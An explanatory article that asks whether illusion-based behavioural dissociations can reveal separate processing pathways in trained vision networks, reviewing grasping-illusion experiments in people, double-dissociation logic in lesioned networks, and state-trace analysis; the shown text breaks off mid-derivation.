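# Can behavioural tests show separate processing pathways in a trained vision network?

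## What would it mean for a vision network to have separate pathways?

A vision network is an artificial neural network that takes an image as input and returns one or more outputs about it, such as an object's name, size or position, or a worded answer to a question. During training, an algorithm runs many images through the network, compares the outputs with the desired ones, and adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce the difference. Nobody specifies by hand how the network should compute each output, so a network that returns both a size and a position may compute them with the same internal parts or with different ones.

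Researchers who study human vision faced the same uncertainty about the brain, and visual illusions were one of their tools. If an illusion distorts one response but leaves another accurate, the two responses may seem to come from separate processing. Whether that conclusion also applies to a trained network depends partly on what "separate" means, and the word has at least four meanings here.

### Layers, units and outputs

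A network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, and applies a fixed non-linear function to the sum, often one that replaces negative values with zero. In a convolutional network, a common design for vision, each unit takes its input from a small patch of the previous layer, and the same weights apply at every position in the image.

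For each image, a layer with n units produces n numbers. The layer's activity is the vector of these numbers, h = (h₁, …, hₙ), which is a point in n-dimensional space.

Networks with several outputs often have a shared trunk followed by separate output heads. The trunk consists of the layers that all the outputs use, and each head is a final layer that produces one output. In the simplest case, a head computes a weighted sum of the activity in the last trunk layer. A size head computes w_size · h, where h is the list of activities in that layer, w_size is the head's own list of weights, and the dot means "multiply the two lists entry by entry and add the results". A position head does the same with different weights. An output measure is any quantity a researcher uses to score the network's response, such as an estimated size, a grip width, a direction of motion or a worded answer.

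### Illusions and the two visual streams

The survey *Illusions in Humans and AI* (2025) describes an illusion as a mismatch between a stimulus's physical properties and how a viewer perceives it. In the Ebbinghaus figure, two circles of equal size sit side by side, one surrounded by large circles and the other by small ones. Most adults see the one surrounded by large circles as smaller. The central circle is the target, and the surrounding circles are the inducing elements, which cause the error. The illusion effect is the change that the inducing elements produce in an output measure while the target stays the same. It can be measured in a network without deciding whether the network perceives anything. For example, if a network estimates a circle's diameter at 50 pixels when the circle is alone and 47 when large circles surround it, the illusion effect is −3 pixels.

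The idea that vision divides into pathways comes from neuroscience. In 1982 Leslie Ungerleider and Mortimer Mishkin proposed that two streams of processing leave the primary visual cortex, or V1, where visual signals first reach the cortex. The ventral stream runs into the temporal lobe and serves the recognition of objects, while the dorsal stream runs into the parietal lobe and serves the perception of where they are. In *Separate visual pathways for perception and action* (1992), Melvyn Goodale and David Milner kept both streams but proposed that the ventral stream plays the major role in identifying objects, while the dorsal stream transforms visual information into a form that can guide actions towards them. On their account, the brain may compute one description of an object to recognise it and, independently, another to shape the hand to pick it up. Later experiments used illusions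 to test this version of the two visual streams hypothesis, comparing people's judgements of size with how wide they opened their hand as they reached to grasp.

Much of the early evidence for two streams came from dissociations. A single dissociation occurs when a manipulation changes one output measure and leaves another unchanged, or changes it much less. A double dissociation needs two manipulations, one that changes measure A and spares B, and another that does the reverse. Baker and Kravitz, in *Insights from the Evolving Model of Two Cortical Visual Pathways* (2024), describe a classic example from monkeys. In a "landmark" task, the monkey earned a reward by choosing whichever of two covered food wells was closer to an object. In a second task, it had to choose a particular one of two objects. Damage to the parietal cortex impaired the landmark task, and damage to the temporal cortex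 impaired the choice between objects.

A lesion that harms vision but spares touch might show only that vision is the more vulnerable of two abilities that depend on the same tissue, as Davies explains in *Double Dissociation* (2010). Hans-Lukas Teuber, who named the double dissociation in 1955, therefore also asked for a second lesion that harms touch but spares vision.

The lesions in the monkey experiments changed the system itself, whereas an illusion changes only the image. A test with illusions is therefore a behavioural probe, meaning that it uses only inputs and outputs, and any conclusion it supports about internal parts is an inference.

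### Tools for looking inside

A researcher can also make the equivalent of a lesion in an artificial network by ablation, which means removing or silencing part of the network, for instance by fixing the activity of some units at zero. According to Davies, neuropsychologists have to assume that brain damage takes components away and adds none. Ablating a trained network necessarily meets that condition, but retraining the network without the ablated part may not, because the network may learn another way to produce the same output.

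A subspace of a layer's activity is the set of all vectors that can be made by scaling and adding a few chosen directions. Each direction can involve many units, so a subspace need not correspond to any particular group of units.

A linear decoder is a linear model trained to read some quantity from a network's internal activity. (Many papers call this a linear probe, which is easy to confuse with a behavioural probe.) In *Understanding Cortical Streams from a Computational Perspective*, Han and Sereno (2024) trained a network only to tell whether a t-shirt, a pair of trousers and a shoe appeared in their normal order or scrambled. Decoders could still read the figure's location and orientation from the second-to-last layer. This shows that the layer contains the information, but not whether the network's output depends on it.

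### Four claims about separate pathways

A functional pathway is a set of internal components that computes one output and that a researcher can alter without changing another output. What counts as a component varies between claims.

Separate pathways can mean separate wiring. Han and Sereno compared networks of two designs with equal numbers of units. Where the single-pathway network has a layer of 200 units, the two-pathway network has two groups of 100 with no connections between them. If each unit connects to every unit in the next layer of its pathway, the single-pathway network has 200 × 200 = 40,000 weights between two such layers. The two-pathway network has 2 × 100 × 100 = 20,000, because it lacks the 20,000 connections between pathways. Anyone with the network's code can check whether the wiring is separate without testing the network on images.

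Testing the same claim in a brain takes surgery. Mishkin and his colleagues damaged the temporal or parietal cortex in one hemisphere of a monkey's brain and V1 in the other, so the surviving V1 could reach the surviving higher area only through connections between the hemispheres. They then cut the corpus callosum, the fibre bundle that carries those connections, and the resulting deficits showed that the route from V1 mattered for the task. Later anatomical work has shown a much more complicated arrangement. Baker and Kravitz describe each stream as a recurrent network with connections that skip levels, and they list several links between the streams. They still think the division is useful, because connections are denser within a stream than between streams. But they say the field needs thresholds for how much denser the connections must be before a set of regions counts as a pathway.

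Pathways with separate wiring can also carry the same kind of information. Han and Sereno's recognition network carried location information even though it had no connection to any network they had trained on location.

A claim about units says that different outputs depend on different units, even though the network's wiring is shared. Every unit in the trunk may be able to influence every output, but training may leave the size head dependent on one group of units and the position head on another. Silencing the first group would then disrupt the network's size estimates but not its position estimates. The architecture does not show this separation, so a researcher has to find it in the trained weights or by ablation.

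Two outputs can also use all the same units and still depend on different subspaces. The smallest example has two units with activities h₁ and h₂, and two outputs, A = h₁ + h₂ and B = h₁ − h₂. If the activity is (3, 1), A is 4 and B is 2. Silencing the first unit gives (0, 1), which changes A to 1 and B to −1, and silencing the second gives (3, 0), which makes both outputs 3. Because each ablation changes both outputs, A and B appear to share everything. But (3, 1) is also the sum of (2, 2) and (1, −1). Removing (2, 2) leaves (1, −1), which reduces A to 0 and keeps B at 2, so the outputs depend on separate subspaces.

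The remaining claim differs from a claim about parallel routes, though the two are easily confused. A network may have a single route whose successive stages carry different things, and its outputs may draw on different stages. Davies gives an example from memory research. In the 1960s the dominant model held that information reaches long-term memory through short-term memory. The patient HM, who had lost parts of both temporal lobes to surgery, could repeat six digits in order but could not commit new events to long-term memory. His case alone gave no reason to add a second route, because the damage could lie beyond the short-term stage of a single route. The patient KF, by contrast, could recall only the first of two digits, yet he learned new material normally. That should have been impossible if everything had to pass through short-term memory, so his case moved opinion towards models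 with a second route.

The same thing can happen with an illusion. Some networks attach their heads at different depths, and if the error enters the trunk between two heads, only the later output will show it. Human illusions also arise at various stages, according to the survey of illusions. The Zöllner illusion, in which people misjudge the angles of parallel lines, may come from neurons that respond to orientation, whereas distortions like the Ponzo illusion, in which converging lines make equal bars look unequal, can arise later, when the brain combines cues to depth and size.

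*ImageNet-trained deep neural network exhibits illusion-like response to the Scintillating Grid* (2019), a preprint, reports tests of VGG-19, an image classifier with sixteen convolutional layers followed by three others. The Scintillating Grid is a lattice of grey lines with white discs at the crossings, in which people see flickering dark spots. An illusion-like response appeared abruptly at the thirteenth convolutional layer, disappeared at the fifteenth, and returned after the sixteenth, persisting up to the final layer. Outputs taken from the tenth layer and the last could therefore respond differently to this figure, even though VGG-19's layers form a single pathway.

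### The point of divergence

One difficulty affects every network with two heads. The heads have different weights, or they would give the same output, and different weights are nearly enough to guarantee some separation. Call the weights of the heads w_A and w_B, and suppose someone adds a vector d to the activity of the last trunk layer. Output A changes by w_A · d and output B by w_B · d. Now choose

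d = w_B − [(w_A · w_B) / (w_A · w_A)] w_A.

The vector d is w_B with its component along w_A removed. Since w_A · d = 0, moving along d leaves output A unchanged, while output B increases unless one set of weights is a multiple of the other. This works even for two heads with random weights. Almost any two outputs therefore have separate subspaces at the last shared layer, so finding such subspaces shows very little about how the network processes images.

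The better question is how early the computations for two outputs diverge. The point of divergence is the earliest layer at which they use separable components. At one extreme are two networks that share only the image, which diverge at the first layer. At the other is a network whose outputs depend on the same components throughout the trunk and differ only in how the heads weight the result. Most people who speak of separate pathways mean something closer to the first case. But an illusion can affect only one output in either case. If the surrounding circles shift the trunk's final activity by something close to the vector d above, B will be wrong and A will be right, however much processing they share.

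Pathways should count as separate only if a researcher can alter them separately across many images. For any single image, a researcher can usually find a tiny adjustment, at any layer or even in the pixels, that changes one output but not the other. Because the layers between the adjustment and the outputs are non-linear, the same adjustment may well change both outputs on a different image. A pathway should therefore be a fixed set of components that a researcher can alter with the same selective effect across the whole range of images in question.

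Even so, the answer may depend on the kind of component. In the two-unit example above, A and B have diverged if the components are subspaces but not if they are units, so a stated point of divergence means little unless the kind of component is also stated. There may also be no sharp point of divergence. *Visual pathways from the perspective of cost functions* (2017) reports that even in a network trained for two unrelated tasks, some features in every layer contributed to both. Separation in such a network is a matter of degree, and measuring it is a task for experiments that intervene inside the network.

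## What did illusions show about separate visual streams in people?

Before researchers tested healthy people with illusions, the main human evidence for separate visual streams came from brain damage. One patient, DF, had damage to her occipito-temporal cortex, in the ventral stream. She could not identify objects or tell them apart by sight, but her grasp was accurate and well formed when she reached for them. Haffenden and Goodale (1998), in *The Effect of Pictorial Illusion on Prehension and Perception*, contrast her with patients who have damage high in the posterior parietal cortex, in the dorsal stream. Those patients often cannot use an object's size, shape, orientation or location to guide their hand, although many can still identify the object.

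Goodale and Milner took this double dissociation as evidence for their division between perception and action, but other researchers have interpreted DF's case differently. Thomas Schenk found that her performance depended on whether a task needed egocentric information (where things are relative to the body) or allocentric information (where they are relative to each other). Smeets and Brenner (2006), in *10 Years of Illusions*, cite this as a sign that even DF's deficits do not match the division between perception and action. In 2012 Schenk also reported that the dissociation disappeared when DF got no feedback from touching the objects. Milner, Goodale and their colleagues have defended their original interpretation. Kopiske, Bruno and colleagues (2016), in *The functional subdivision of the visual brain*, conclude that studies of patients may not settle the question, which makes evidence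 from healthy people especially important.

### The grasping experiment of 1995

If a healthy brain processes size separately for perception and for action, the size a person perceives and the size that guides their hand should sometimes disagree. Haffenden and Goodale explain that an illusion of size seemed a good way to produce this disagreement, because people mostly judge an object's size by comparing it with its neighbours, but have to open their hand by the right absolute amount to pick it up. The Ebbinghaus figure should therefore distort judgements of size but not the grasp.

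As a hand reaches to grasp an object, the thumb and index finger open wider than the object and then close on it. The opening peaks about 70% of the way through the movement, before the fingers touch the object, and this peak increases linearly with the object's size. Many researchers therefore treat it as an indicator of the size estimate that guides the hand.

Aglioti, DeSouza and Goodale (1995), in *Size-contrast illusions deceive the eye but not the hand*, replaced the central circles of the figure with thin plastic discs. Two discs lay side by side, one among large circles and the other among small ones. On some trials the discs had the same diameter and looked different. On others, the disc among the large circles was slightly larger, so that the two looked the same. Half the participants picked up the left disc if the two looked the same and the right disc if they looked different,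 and the other half followed the opposite rule. Each choice therefore showed whether the discs looked the same size to the participant, while a motion tracker recorded how wide the hand opened.

The participants' choices followed the illusion, while their grip mostly followed the real size of the discs. *Grasping Visual Illusions* (Franz, Gegenfurtner and colleagues, 2000) reports an illusion effect of 2.5 mm for perception and 1.6 mm for grip. The difference was statistically significant with 14 participants (p < 0.02), but the grip still showed almost two-thirds of the perceptual effect. Later accounts often described this partial dissociation as stronger than it was. Smeets and Brenner quote Goodale and Milner's claim, in a 2004 book, that the grip "completely resisted the illusion".

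Haffenden and Goodale repeated the experiment with 18 people. They turned off the light as soon as the participant's hand left the table, so that nobody could adjust their grip by watching it approach the disc. They also added a manual estimation task, in which participants held their thumb and finger apart to show how wide the disc looked, without reaching for it. They treated this estimate as a measure of perception that they could compare directly with the grip, because both are distances between the same two fingers. The illusion effect was 4.2 mm in the manual estimates and about 1.0 mm in the grip, and the grip effect was not significantly different from zero.

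### Matching the tasks

Franz and colleagues pointed out that participants in these experiments compared two discs, one that looked too small and one that looked too large, but grasped only one disc at a time. The experimenters then added together the effects of the large and small circles on the grasp. Comparing this sum with the judgement is fair only if the two effects also add together when people compare the discs directly.

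Franz and colleagues measured the illusion in 18 people in two ways. In one, participants adjusted an isolated circle until it matched one of the central circles, and the researchers added the effects for the two figures. In the other, participants adjusted the two central circles until they looked equal. The direct comparison gave a larger effect than the sum of the separate ones, by about 50% according to Kopiske and colleagues. If the 2.5 mm effect from 1995 contains such an excess, dividing it by 1.5 leaves about 1.7 mm, close to the 1.6 mm effect on grip.

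The participants in 1995 had compared both discs just before they reached for one, so perhaps the larger illusion from that comparison should have carried over into the grasp. Franz and colleagues tested this with 12 people, who compared the two central circles directly and then, within a second, compared one of them with an isolated circle. The illusion was still larger in the direct comparison, so making that comparison first had not strengthened the illusion in the second judgement.

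In the grasping experiment, 26 people saw only one figure at a time. They either grasped the disc in the middle or adjusted a circle on a monitor to match it. Special glasses went opaque when the hand began to move. The illusion effects in the two tasks were practically identical (p = 0.94 for the difference). People with a larger perceptual effect also tended to show a larger effect in their grip (correlation 0.34). Grips vary a lot from trial to trial, which lowers the correlation. A model in which both responses use the same size estimate, and the movement adds noise, predicted 0.32.

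### Correcting for the response slope

Even when two tasks match, the same error can produce effects of different sizes in millimetres if the tasks have different response slopes. A response slope is how much a measure changes when the target's real size changes by one unit. Suppose the brain has only one estimate of a disc's size, and the surrounding circles make it 2.0 mm too large. If the grip widens by 0.8 mm for every extra millimetre of disc, the error widens the grip by 0.8 × 2.0 = 1.6 mm. If manual estimates grow by 1.6 mm for every extra millimetre, the same error increases them by 1.6 × 2.0 = 3.2 mm. Anyone who compared these raw effects would wrongly conclude that the illusion was twice as strong in perception as in action.

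Dividing each effect by its own slope removes the difference, since 1.6 / 0.8 = 2.0 and 3.2 / 1.6 = 2.0. The result is the corrected illusion effect:

corrected illusion effect = illusion effect / response slope.

The corrected illusion effect is the real change in size that would have changed the response by as much as the illusion did. Researchers vary the target's real size, fit a line to the responses, and use the line's slope to calculate the corrected effect, so any uncertainty in the slope carries over into that effect.

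Slopes like these occur in practice. Kopiske and colleagues report that manual estimates in Haffenden and Goodale's experiment grew by about 1.6 mm for each millimetre of real size. Dividing the 4.2 mm effect on manual estimates by 1.6 gives 2.6 mm. Haffenden and Goodale also found that the disc among the large circles had to be 2.44 mm larger on average for the two discs to look equal, which agrees well with the corrected effect. A typical slope for grasping is 0.82, so the same correction raises the 1.0 mm effect on grip to 1.2 mm. After correction, the effect on manual estimates is still about twice the effect on grip, down from about four times.

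Goodale and some of his colleagues are sceptical of the correction. Kopiske and colleagues defend it by comparing two tasks that both sides consider perceptual, manual estimation and ordinary size matching. In their data, the illusion effects in these tasks differed significantly in five of six comparisons before the correction, but in only two after it. Without the correction, the reasoning used to separate perception from action would therefore also separate these two perceptual tasks from each other.

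The correction assumes that the surrounding circles change the response only by changing the estimate of size. If they also make people open their hand wider or narrower for some other reason, dividing by the slope will not remove that part of the effect.

### From the grip to the streams

Smeets and Brenner argue that the popular reading of the 1995 experiment depends on four claims:

1. Choosing which disc to grasp is a perceptual process, which takes place in the ventral stream.
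2. The illusion clearly influences that choice.
3. Peak grip opening is a good measure of how the brain processes size for action.
4. The illusion does not affect peak grip opening.

Critics accept that the illusion influences the choice but doubt the other claims. The original data already contradicted the claim that the illusion does not affect the grip. Kopiske and colleagues list six experiments from 1995 to 2003 with similar displays, in which the illusion changed the grip by 0.95 to 1.6 mm.

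Smeets and Brenner's doubt about the choice of disc comes from a pointing experiment. People had to point as fast as possible at a red square shown with a green one. On some trials the squares swapped colours just as the hand started to move, and people began to redirect their hand about 120 milliseconds later. Earlier studies had linked such fast corrections to the dorsal stream by disrupting the posterior parietal cortex with magnetic pulses or studying a patient with damage there. Smeets and Brenner infer that the dorsal stream can select a target, so choosing a disc may be part of the action. The argument is indirect, because judging whether two discs look the same size may not work like redirecting a movement when colours change. It is also weaker against later experiments that measured perception in a separate task.

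They still doubt whether grip is a good measure, because in their own model of grasping, the brain guides the finger and thumb to positions on the object and may not use its size at all. Even if the brain does use size, people may treat the surrounding circles as obstacles, which could also affect the hand.

### Surrounding circles as obstacles

Haffenden and Goodale had already suggested in 1998 that grasping a disc inside a ring of circles might be like reaching into a hole. This idea has developed into two versions with opposite implications. In one, which Whitwell, Garach and colleagues (2022) describe in *Looking at the Ebbinghaus illusion*, people open their hand less when the gap between the disc and the circles is narrower. Small circles usually leave a narrower gap and also make the disc look larger, so avoiding the circles would counteract the illusion's effect on the grip and could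 hide it. That would undermine the evidence for separate streams.

The obstacle-avoidance explanation that Kopiske and colleagues tested would reconcile the illusion's effect on grip with separate visual streams. In the usual display, the gap between the disc and the large circles is about as wide as a finger, so people may narrow their grip to fit their fingers into it. The gap between the disc and the small circles is too narrow for this, so people may open their hand around the whole figure. Their grip would then be wider with small circles even if the brain's action system judged the disc's size accurately.

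Haffenden, Schiff and Goodale found support for this second version in 2001. They moved the small circles as far from the disc as the large circles were, and the grip became almost the same as with large circles. In 2003 Franz, Bülthoff and Fahle repeated the experiment with 52 people instead of 18 and added a display with large circles close to the disc. In their data, the size of the circles determined the grip.

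Kopiske and colleagues tried to resolve the conflict by testing 144 people, 36 each in Parma, Aberdeen, Hamburg and Erlangen. Reviewers approved the methods before anyone collected data. The participants grasped discs of 28, 30 and 32 mm in each of the four displays. They also matched the discs to a printed series of circles and made manual estimates, both with and without sight of their hand.

| Surrounding circles | Gap between disc and circles | Mean peak grip opening |
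|---|---|---|
| Small, near | 3–5 mm | 69.12 mm |
| Small, far | 11–13 mm | 68.53 mm |
| Large, near | 3–5 mm | 68.03 mm |
| Large, far | 11–13 mm | 67.97 mm |

The middle rows provide the clearest test. People's grip was half a millimetre narrower with large, near circles than with small, far ones (p = 0.008), as expected if grip followed perceived size. If people were avoiding obstacles, it should have been wider.

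In the traditional comparison, between small, near circles and large, far ones, the illusion effect on grip was 1.15 mm. The response slope was 0.92 for grasping, 1.19 for size matching, and 1.41 and 1.60 for manual estimates with and without sight of the hand. Kopiske and colleagues compared the corrected effect on grip with the corrected effect in each of the three perceptual tasks, for three pairs of displays. Only one of the nine comparisons showed a significant difference, and it was no longer significant after adjusting for the number of tests.

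They also ran a test that hardly depends on slopes. For each participant, they found two discs that looked equal in size when one lay among small circles and the other among large ones. The disc among the large circles was on average 1.15 mm (3.9%) wider. If the grip followed real size, it should have reflected that difference. After the slope correction, the grip differed by only 1.0%, which was not significantly different from zero. The match was slightly imperfect, and the same pair also differed by about 1.0% in the size-matching task.

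The correlations between individuals give less support to the idea of a shared size estimate, because the average effects match much better than the effects in individual people do. With the circles far from the disc, the effects on size matching and on the grip had a correlation of 0.18, although noise in the two measures would have allowed one of up to 0.61. With the circles near the disc, the correlation was −0.04. Some correlations with manual estimates were stronger, and five of the nine between the grip and the perceptual tasks were significant. But the researchers' preplanned Bayesian analysis compared no correlation with the highest possible one, and it favoured no correlation in five of the nine cases. They later judged this a poor comparison and allowed for any value in between, and the revised analysis favoured a positive correlation in five cases.

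The circles can still affect how people reach. De Grave and colleagues found in 2005 that rotating the ring of circles changed the orientation of the hand but not the peak grip opening. Kopiske and colleagues reject only the claim that avoiding the circles produces an illusion-like effect on peak opening.

### Real size against illusory size

Ganel, Tanzer and Goodale (2008) avoided the problem of slopes in another way, using a different illusion. In *A Double Dissociation Between Action and Perception*, they placed two objects of slightly different length in a version of the Ponzo illusion, the figure with converging lines, so that the illusion worked against the real difference. Participants judged the longer object to be the shorter one, yet they opened their hand wider for it.

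Different response slopes cannot explain this reversal. If both responses increased with the same estimate of length, the object with the larger estimate would get the larger response in both tasks, even if a shallow slope made the difference small in one of them.

However, this result can occur even if the illusion affects the grip. Suppose the illusion shifts perceived length by 2.0 mm and the grip by 1.0 mm, and one object is really 1.5 mm longer. The illusion will make that object look 0.5 mm shorter, but the hand will still open 0.5 mm wider for it. Kopiske and colleagues note that the method can only set an upper limit on the illusion's effect on the grip. In this example, that limit is 1.5 mm.

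Unmatched tasks could still produce the reversal. If people compare two objects in one task and grasp a single object in the other, the comparison may enlarge the illusion enough to outweigh the real difference. Kopiske and colleagues raise this concern about the Ponzo experiment and add that the illusion might arise before the two streams divide.

One way to remove the mismatch is to have people grasp both objects at once, one with each hand. Whitwell and colleagues describe several such experiments. Dewar and Carey found in 2006 that the grip resisted the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads change a line's apparent length, and Ozana and Ganel reported similar results in 2020 for the Ponzo illusion and another size illusion. But Foster and colleagues found no such dissociation in 2012 when participants could not see throughout the reach. This difference is important because vision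 during the movement might let people correct a grip that began with the wrong size.

### Where people look

Whitwell and colleagues returned to the original display with two discs to test what they call the attention account, which they attribute to Franz's group and others. According to this account, people look back and forth between the two discs when they judge whether they look the same, and this may strengthen the contrast. When people reach for one disc, they look mainly at that disc, so only its own surrounding circles affect the grip. If this explains the dissociation, people should also look back and forth more when making manual estimates than when grasping, because manual estimates show the larger illusion.

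The researchers recruited 24 people and first measured how much two discs had to differ to look equal, which averaged 2.6 mm. The participants then wore an eye tracker while they judged the discs by pressing a key, grasped one of them, or estimated its size with their finger and thumb. Before each response they decided whether the discs looked the same, and a rule like the one from 1995 determined which disc they should use. The researchers turned the display around on half the trials, partly so that people would not learn from touch how wide to open their hand for each disc.

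The illusion had no significant effect on the grip, but it had a significant effect on the manual estimates, about as large as in the initial judgements. Correcting for the slopes (0.84 for the grip and 1.15 for the manual estimates) did not change the conclusion.

People's eye movements did not fit the attention account. While preparing to respond, participants looked from one disc to the other less often for manual estimates than for grasps. Once the hand was moving, the tasks did not differ significantly in how often people looked across the display or in the share of looking time they spent on the chosen disc. The width of the gap did not explain the results either. When the discs had the same real size, the grip did not change significantly with the gap.

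These results are hard for Franz and colleagues to explain. In their experiment, comparing two circles directly did not enlarge the illusion in a judgement of one circle made immediately afterwards. Whitwell's participants also estimated one disc after comparing two, so their estimates should have shown only the weaker illusion, but the illusion was as large as in the direct comparison. Perhaps manual estimates differ from other perceptual measures even after the slope correction. Franz and colleagues had warned in 2000 against inferring a dissociation from manual estimates alone, because researchers understand them less well than the classic measures.

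Whitwell's grip results also differ from the earlier ones. In all six experiments on Kopiske's list, and in Kopiske's own study of 144 people, participants opened their grip wider when the disc looked larger. Whitwell and colleagues recorded 24 grasps from each participant and may have missed a small effect. But missing a small effect would not explain the significant difference between the grip and the manual estimates.

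### Where the dispute stands

The two sides still disagree about which display gives a fair test. Kopiske and colleagues prefer a single figure, because with two figures people can compare discs in one task but not in the other. Whitwell and colleagues reply that a single figure lacks the larger arrangement that the perceptual system normally uses, and so removes part of what distinguishes perception from action. For a single Ebbinghaus figure, the evidence now favours the view that the illusion affects perception and grasping similarly. With two figures, and with some other illusions, grip is still sometimes less affected than perception.

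Most published studies report a smaller illusion effect on action than on perception, but Smeets and Brenner explain why this record is biased, so counting studies will not settle whether people have separate visual streams. Researchers call a display an illusion only if it affects perception. If it affects only movement, they call its parts distractors, and the result is not counted among illusion studies. They also tend to pick the perceptual task that shows the largest effect.

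Equal effects of an illusion on perception and action would not refute the two visual streams hypothesis either. Its defenders can reply that the illusion arises before the streams divide, or that perception influenced the measure of action. Smeets and Brenner doubt that any experiment of this kind could force defenders to reject the hypothesis.

They also offer a different explanation for why an illusion affects some responses and spares others. On their view, this depends on which spatial attribute a task uses, such as an object's size or the positions of its edges, and not on whether the task is perceptual or motor. Different tasks may use different attributes, which need not be consistent with each other. In the Ponzo experiments they review, the illusion changed the force with which people lifted an object, although lifting is also an action.

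The induced Roelofs effect shows how a dissociation can arise from a single shared error. When a frame around a target is off-centre, people misjudge where the target is, yet they can still jab at it accurately. For years this looked like clear evidence for separate processing. Later work by Dassonville, Bridgeman and colleagues explained both results by one shift in the direction a person takes to be straight ahead. If the person reports the target's position relative to that direction, the report will be wrong. If they aim their hand relative to it, the two errors cancel and the hand lands on the target. According to Smeets and Brenner, all the recent articles on this effect agreed that its results are compatible with common processing for perception and action.

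People could have two visual streams even if illusions affect their actions. Smeets and Brenner accept that there may be two streams with different roles, and that damage to one may affect some perceptual tasks differently from some motor tasks. Whitwell and colleagues call the resistance of actions to illusions one of the most controversial pieces of evidence for their own position.

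## When does a dissociation between outputs imply separate pathways?

Other dissociations may come from a single shared error, as the induced Roelofs effect does. Neuropsychologists, who study the mind through the effects of brain damage, have long argued about how to recognise such cases, and much of their reasoning applies to illusions.

### One system under unequal demands

A single dissociation may show only that one ability is more vulnerable than another. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) gives the example of a damaged knee, which may impair running but not walking, although both depend on the knee.

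Chatham and Badre (2014) describe the equivalent problem in brain imaging in *How to test cognitive theory with fMRI*. If a change in the task raises activity in one brain region more than in another, both regions may be responding to the same process, one more strongly than the other. Similarly, an illusion may shift one output of a network more than another because both outputs depend on the same process but differ in how strongly they respond to it. The slope correction from the grasping experiments rules out this explanation only if both outputs change linearly with the target's size.

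A single dissociation can still count against a particular model. Nick Chater gives the example of phonological dyslexia, a reading disorder in which people can read most real words but have trouble with made-up ones. Some network models of reading do not reproduce this pattern well, so it is evidence against them, even though it does not show how many components reading has.

### Opposite deficits in two patients

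A double dissociation rules out the simplest version of the knee explanation, because neither task can be the more fragile one in both patients. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, describes two people with deep dyslexia, a disorder that causes reading errors of meaning, such as "tree" for "forest". Patient CAV read 55% of abstract words but only 36% of concrete ones, while patient PW read 67% of concrete words and 13% of abstract ones.

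Damage to a single system can produce some double dissociations, which the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice called resource artefacts. Suppose two tasks draw on the same resource. A patient with 80% of it intact scores 90 on task 1 and 70 on task 2, and a patient with 40% intact scores 20 on task 1 and 40 on task 2. The first patient does better on task 1 than on task 2, and the second does the reverse, which looks like a double dissociation. But the first patient outscores the second on both tasks, so the amount of damage is enough to explain the pattern.

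The patients CAV and PW do not fit this explanation, because CAV read more abstract words than PW but fewer concrete words. If they differed only in how much of one resource they had lost, and losing more never improved reading, one of them would have done at least as well as the other on both kinds of word.

Shallice listed several systems that have no modules but can still produce double dissociations when damaged. One is a topographic map, a sheet of cells in which neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring positions in the visual field. Damage at one end would impair vision on the left, and damage at the other end would impair vision on the right. Yet all the cells do the same kind of processing, and the sheet has no internal boundary.

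Whether such a system has modules depends partly on how "module" is defined. The philosopher Jerry Fodor required a module to be innate, hard-wired and cut off from most of the information elsewhere in the system. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* (Ramminger, Peper and Wendt, 2023) explains that Shallice thought this might be too rigid for neuropsychology. He preferred to ask whether subsystems differ in function, meaning that one can still work, perhaps less efficiently, without the other.

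### Damage to a network that reads words

In 1988 Shallice saw no indication that two lesions in a properly distributed network could produce a strong double dissociation. David Plaut's *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995) appeared to supply an example, using a network that he and Shallice had built to pronounce written words by way of their meanings.

The network had 32 units for letters, 98 for features of meaning and 61 for speech sounds, with layers of ten hidden units between them. Groups of ten "clean-up" units exchanged activity with the meaning and sound units, pulling an almost correct pattern towards the correct one. Plaut and Shallice trained the network on 40 words and gave concrete words more features of meaning than abstract words.

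Plaut's network mostly lost abstract words when he removed connections between the letters and the first hidden layer, and mostly lost concrete words when he removed connections to the clean-up units for meaning. According to Bullinaria, this happened because abstract words, which had fewer features, made less use of the clean-up units and depended more on the direct connections.

Plaut's abstract describes the network as having no separable components. Bullinaria accepts the result but thinks the remaining disagreement is about whether to call the two damaged sites modules. Either way, concrete and abstract words both went through both sets of connections. The damage therefore revealed a division of labour within one route, and a researcher who inferred a separate route for each kind of word would have been wrong.

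Malharin and colleagues repeated the experiment in a simpler network with no hidden layer. Its 51 letter units connected to 113 meaning units, which also connected to each other. They trained ten versions on 80 words and made ten copies of each, which gave 100 simulated patients. They then removed between 10% and 80% of one set of connections at random.

Damage to the connections among the meaning units almost always impaired concrete words more. Damage to the connections from letters to meanings usually impaired abstract words more, but at every level of damage some simulated patients had the opposite deficit. Two simulated patients with damage to the same set of connections could therefore show a double dissociation.

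Chance may explain much of this second result. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* reports a similar pattern in a network with a single route and attributes it to the two tails of a bell curve. If many random lesions affect two tasks about equally on average, a few will happen to affect the first task much more than the second, and a few will do the reverse. A researcher who picks the most extreme case of each kind will find a double dissociation.

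Bullinaria argues that such accidents largely disappear in bigger networks. In his simulations with 30 hidden units, many contributions to an output cancelled out, so a single unit's contribution was often larger than the total, and removing that unit could change the answer. This rarely happened with 100 hidden units, and the apparent double dissociations became single ones as he and Chater made their networks larger. Malharin's network is vulnerable to the same problem because each word has at most four letters. Each meaning unit therefore receives direct input from at most four active letter units, and losing one connection can remove a quarter of that input.

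However, Bullinaria also describes how general damage to a single large network can still produce a strong double dissociation between common words with irregular pronunciations and rare words with regular ones. Frequency and regularity both protect a word from damage, but their relative importance depends on the type of damage.

These experiments compared two kinds of input, whereas a vision network gives two outputs about the same image. But they show why one selective lesion is weak evidence of a separate pathway, unless it remains selective in repeated tests and its effect is larger than random lesions produce.

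The absence of a double dissociation also does not show that a system lacks separate parts. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* describes systematically damaging a simple electrical system whose modules were already known, and concludes that double dissociations typically fail to reveal the modules of such a system.

### State-trace analysis

In 1979 Donald Bamber introduced state-trace analysis, a method for investigating how many internal variables must change to explain the results. This is a narrower question than how many modules a system has. For a network with two outputs, a researcher presents a set of images and plots one output against the other, with one point per image.

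Suppose a single internal variable, θ, carries everything about the images that affects either output. It might be the network's only estimate of a circle's size. If J is a judgement of size and G is a grip width, then

J = g₁(θ) and G = g₂(θ).

The functions g₁ and g₂ can have any shape, as long as both outputs always rise when θ rises. Each value of J then comes from only one value of θ, so it is possible to work backwards from J to θ, which gives θ = g₁⁻¹(J). Substituting this into the equation for G gives

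G = g₂(g₁⁻¹(J)).

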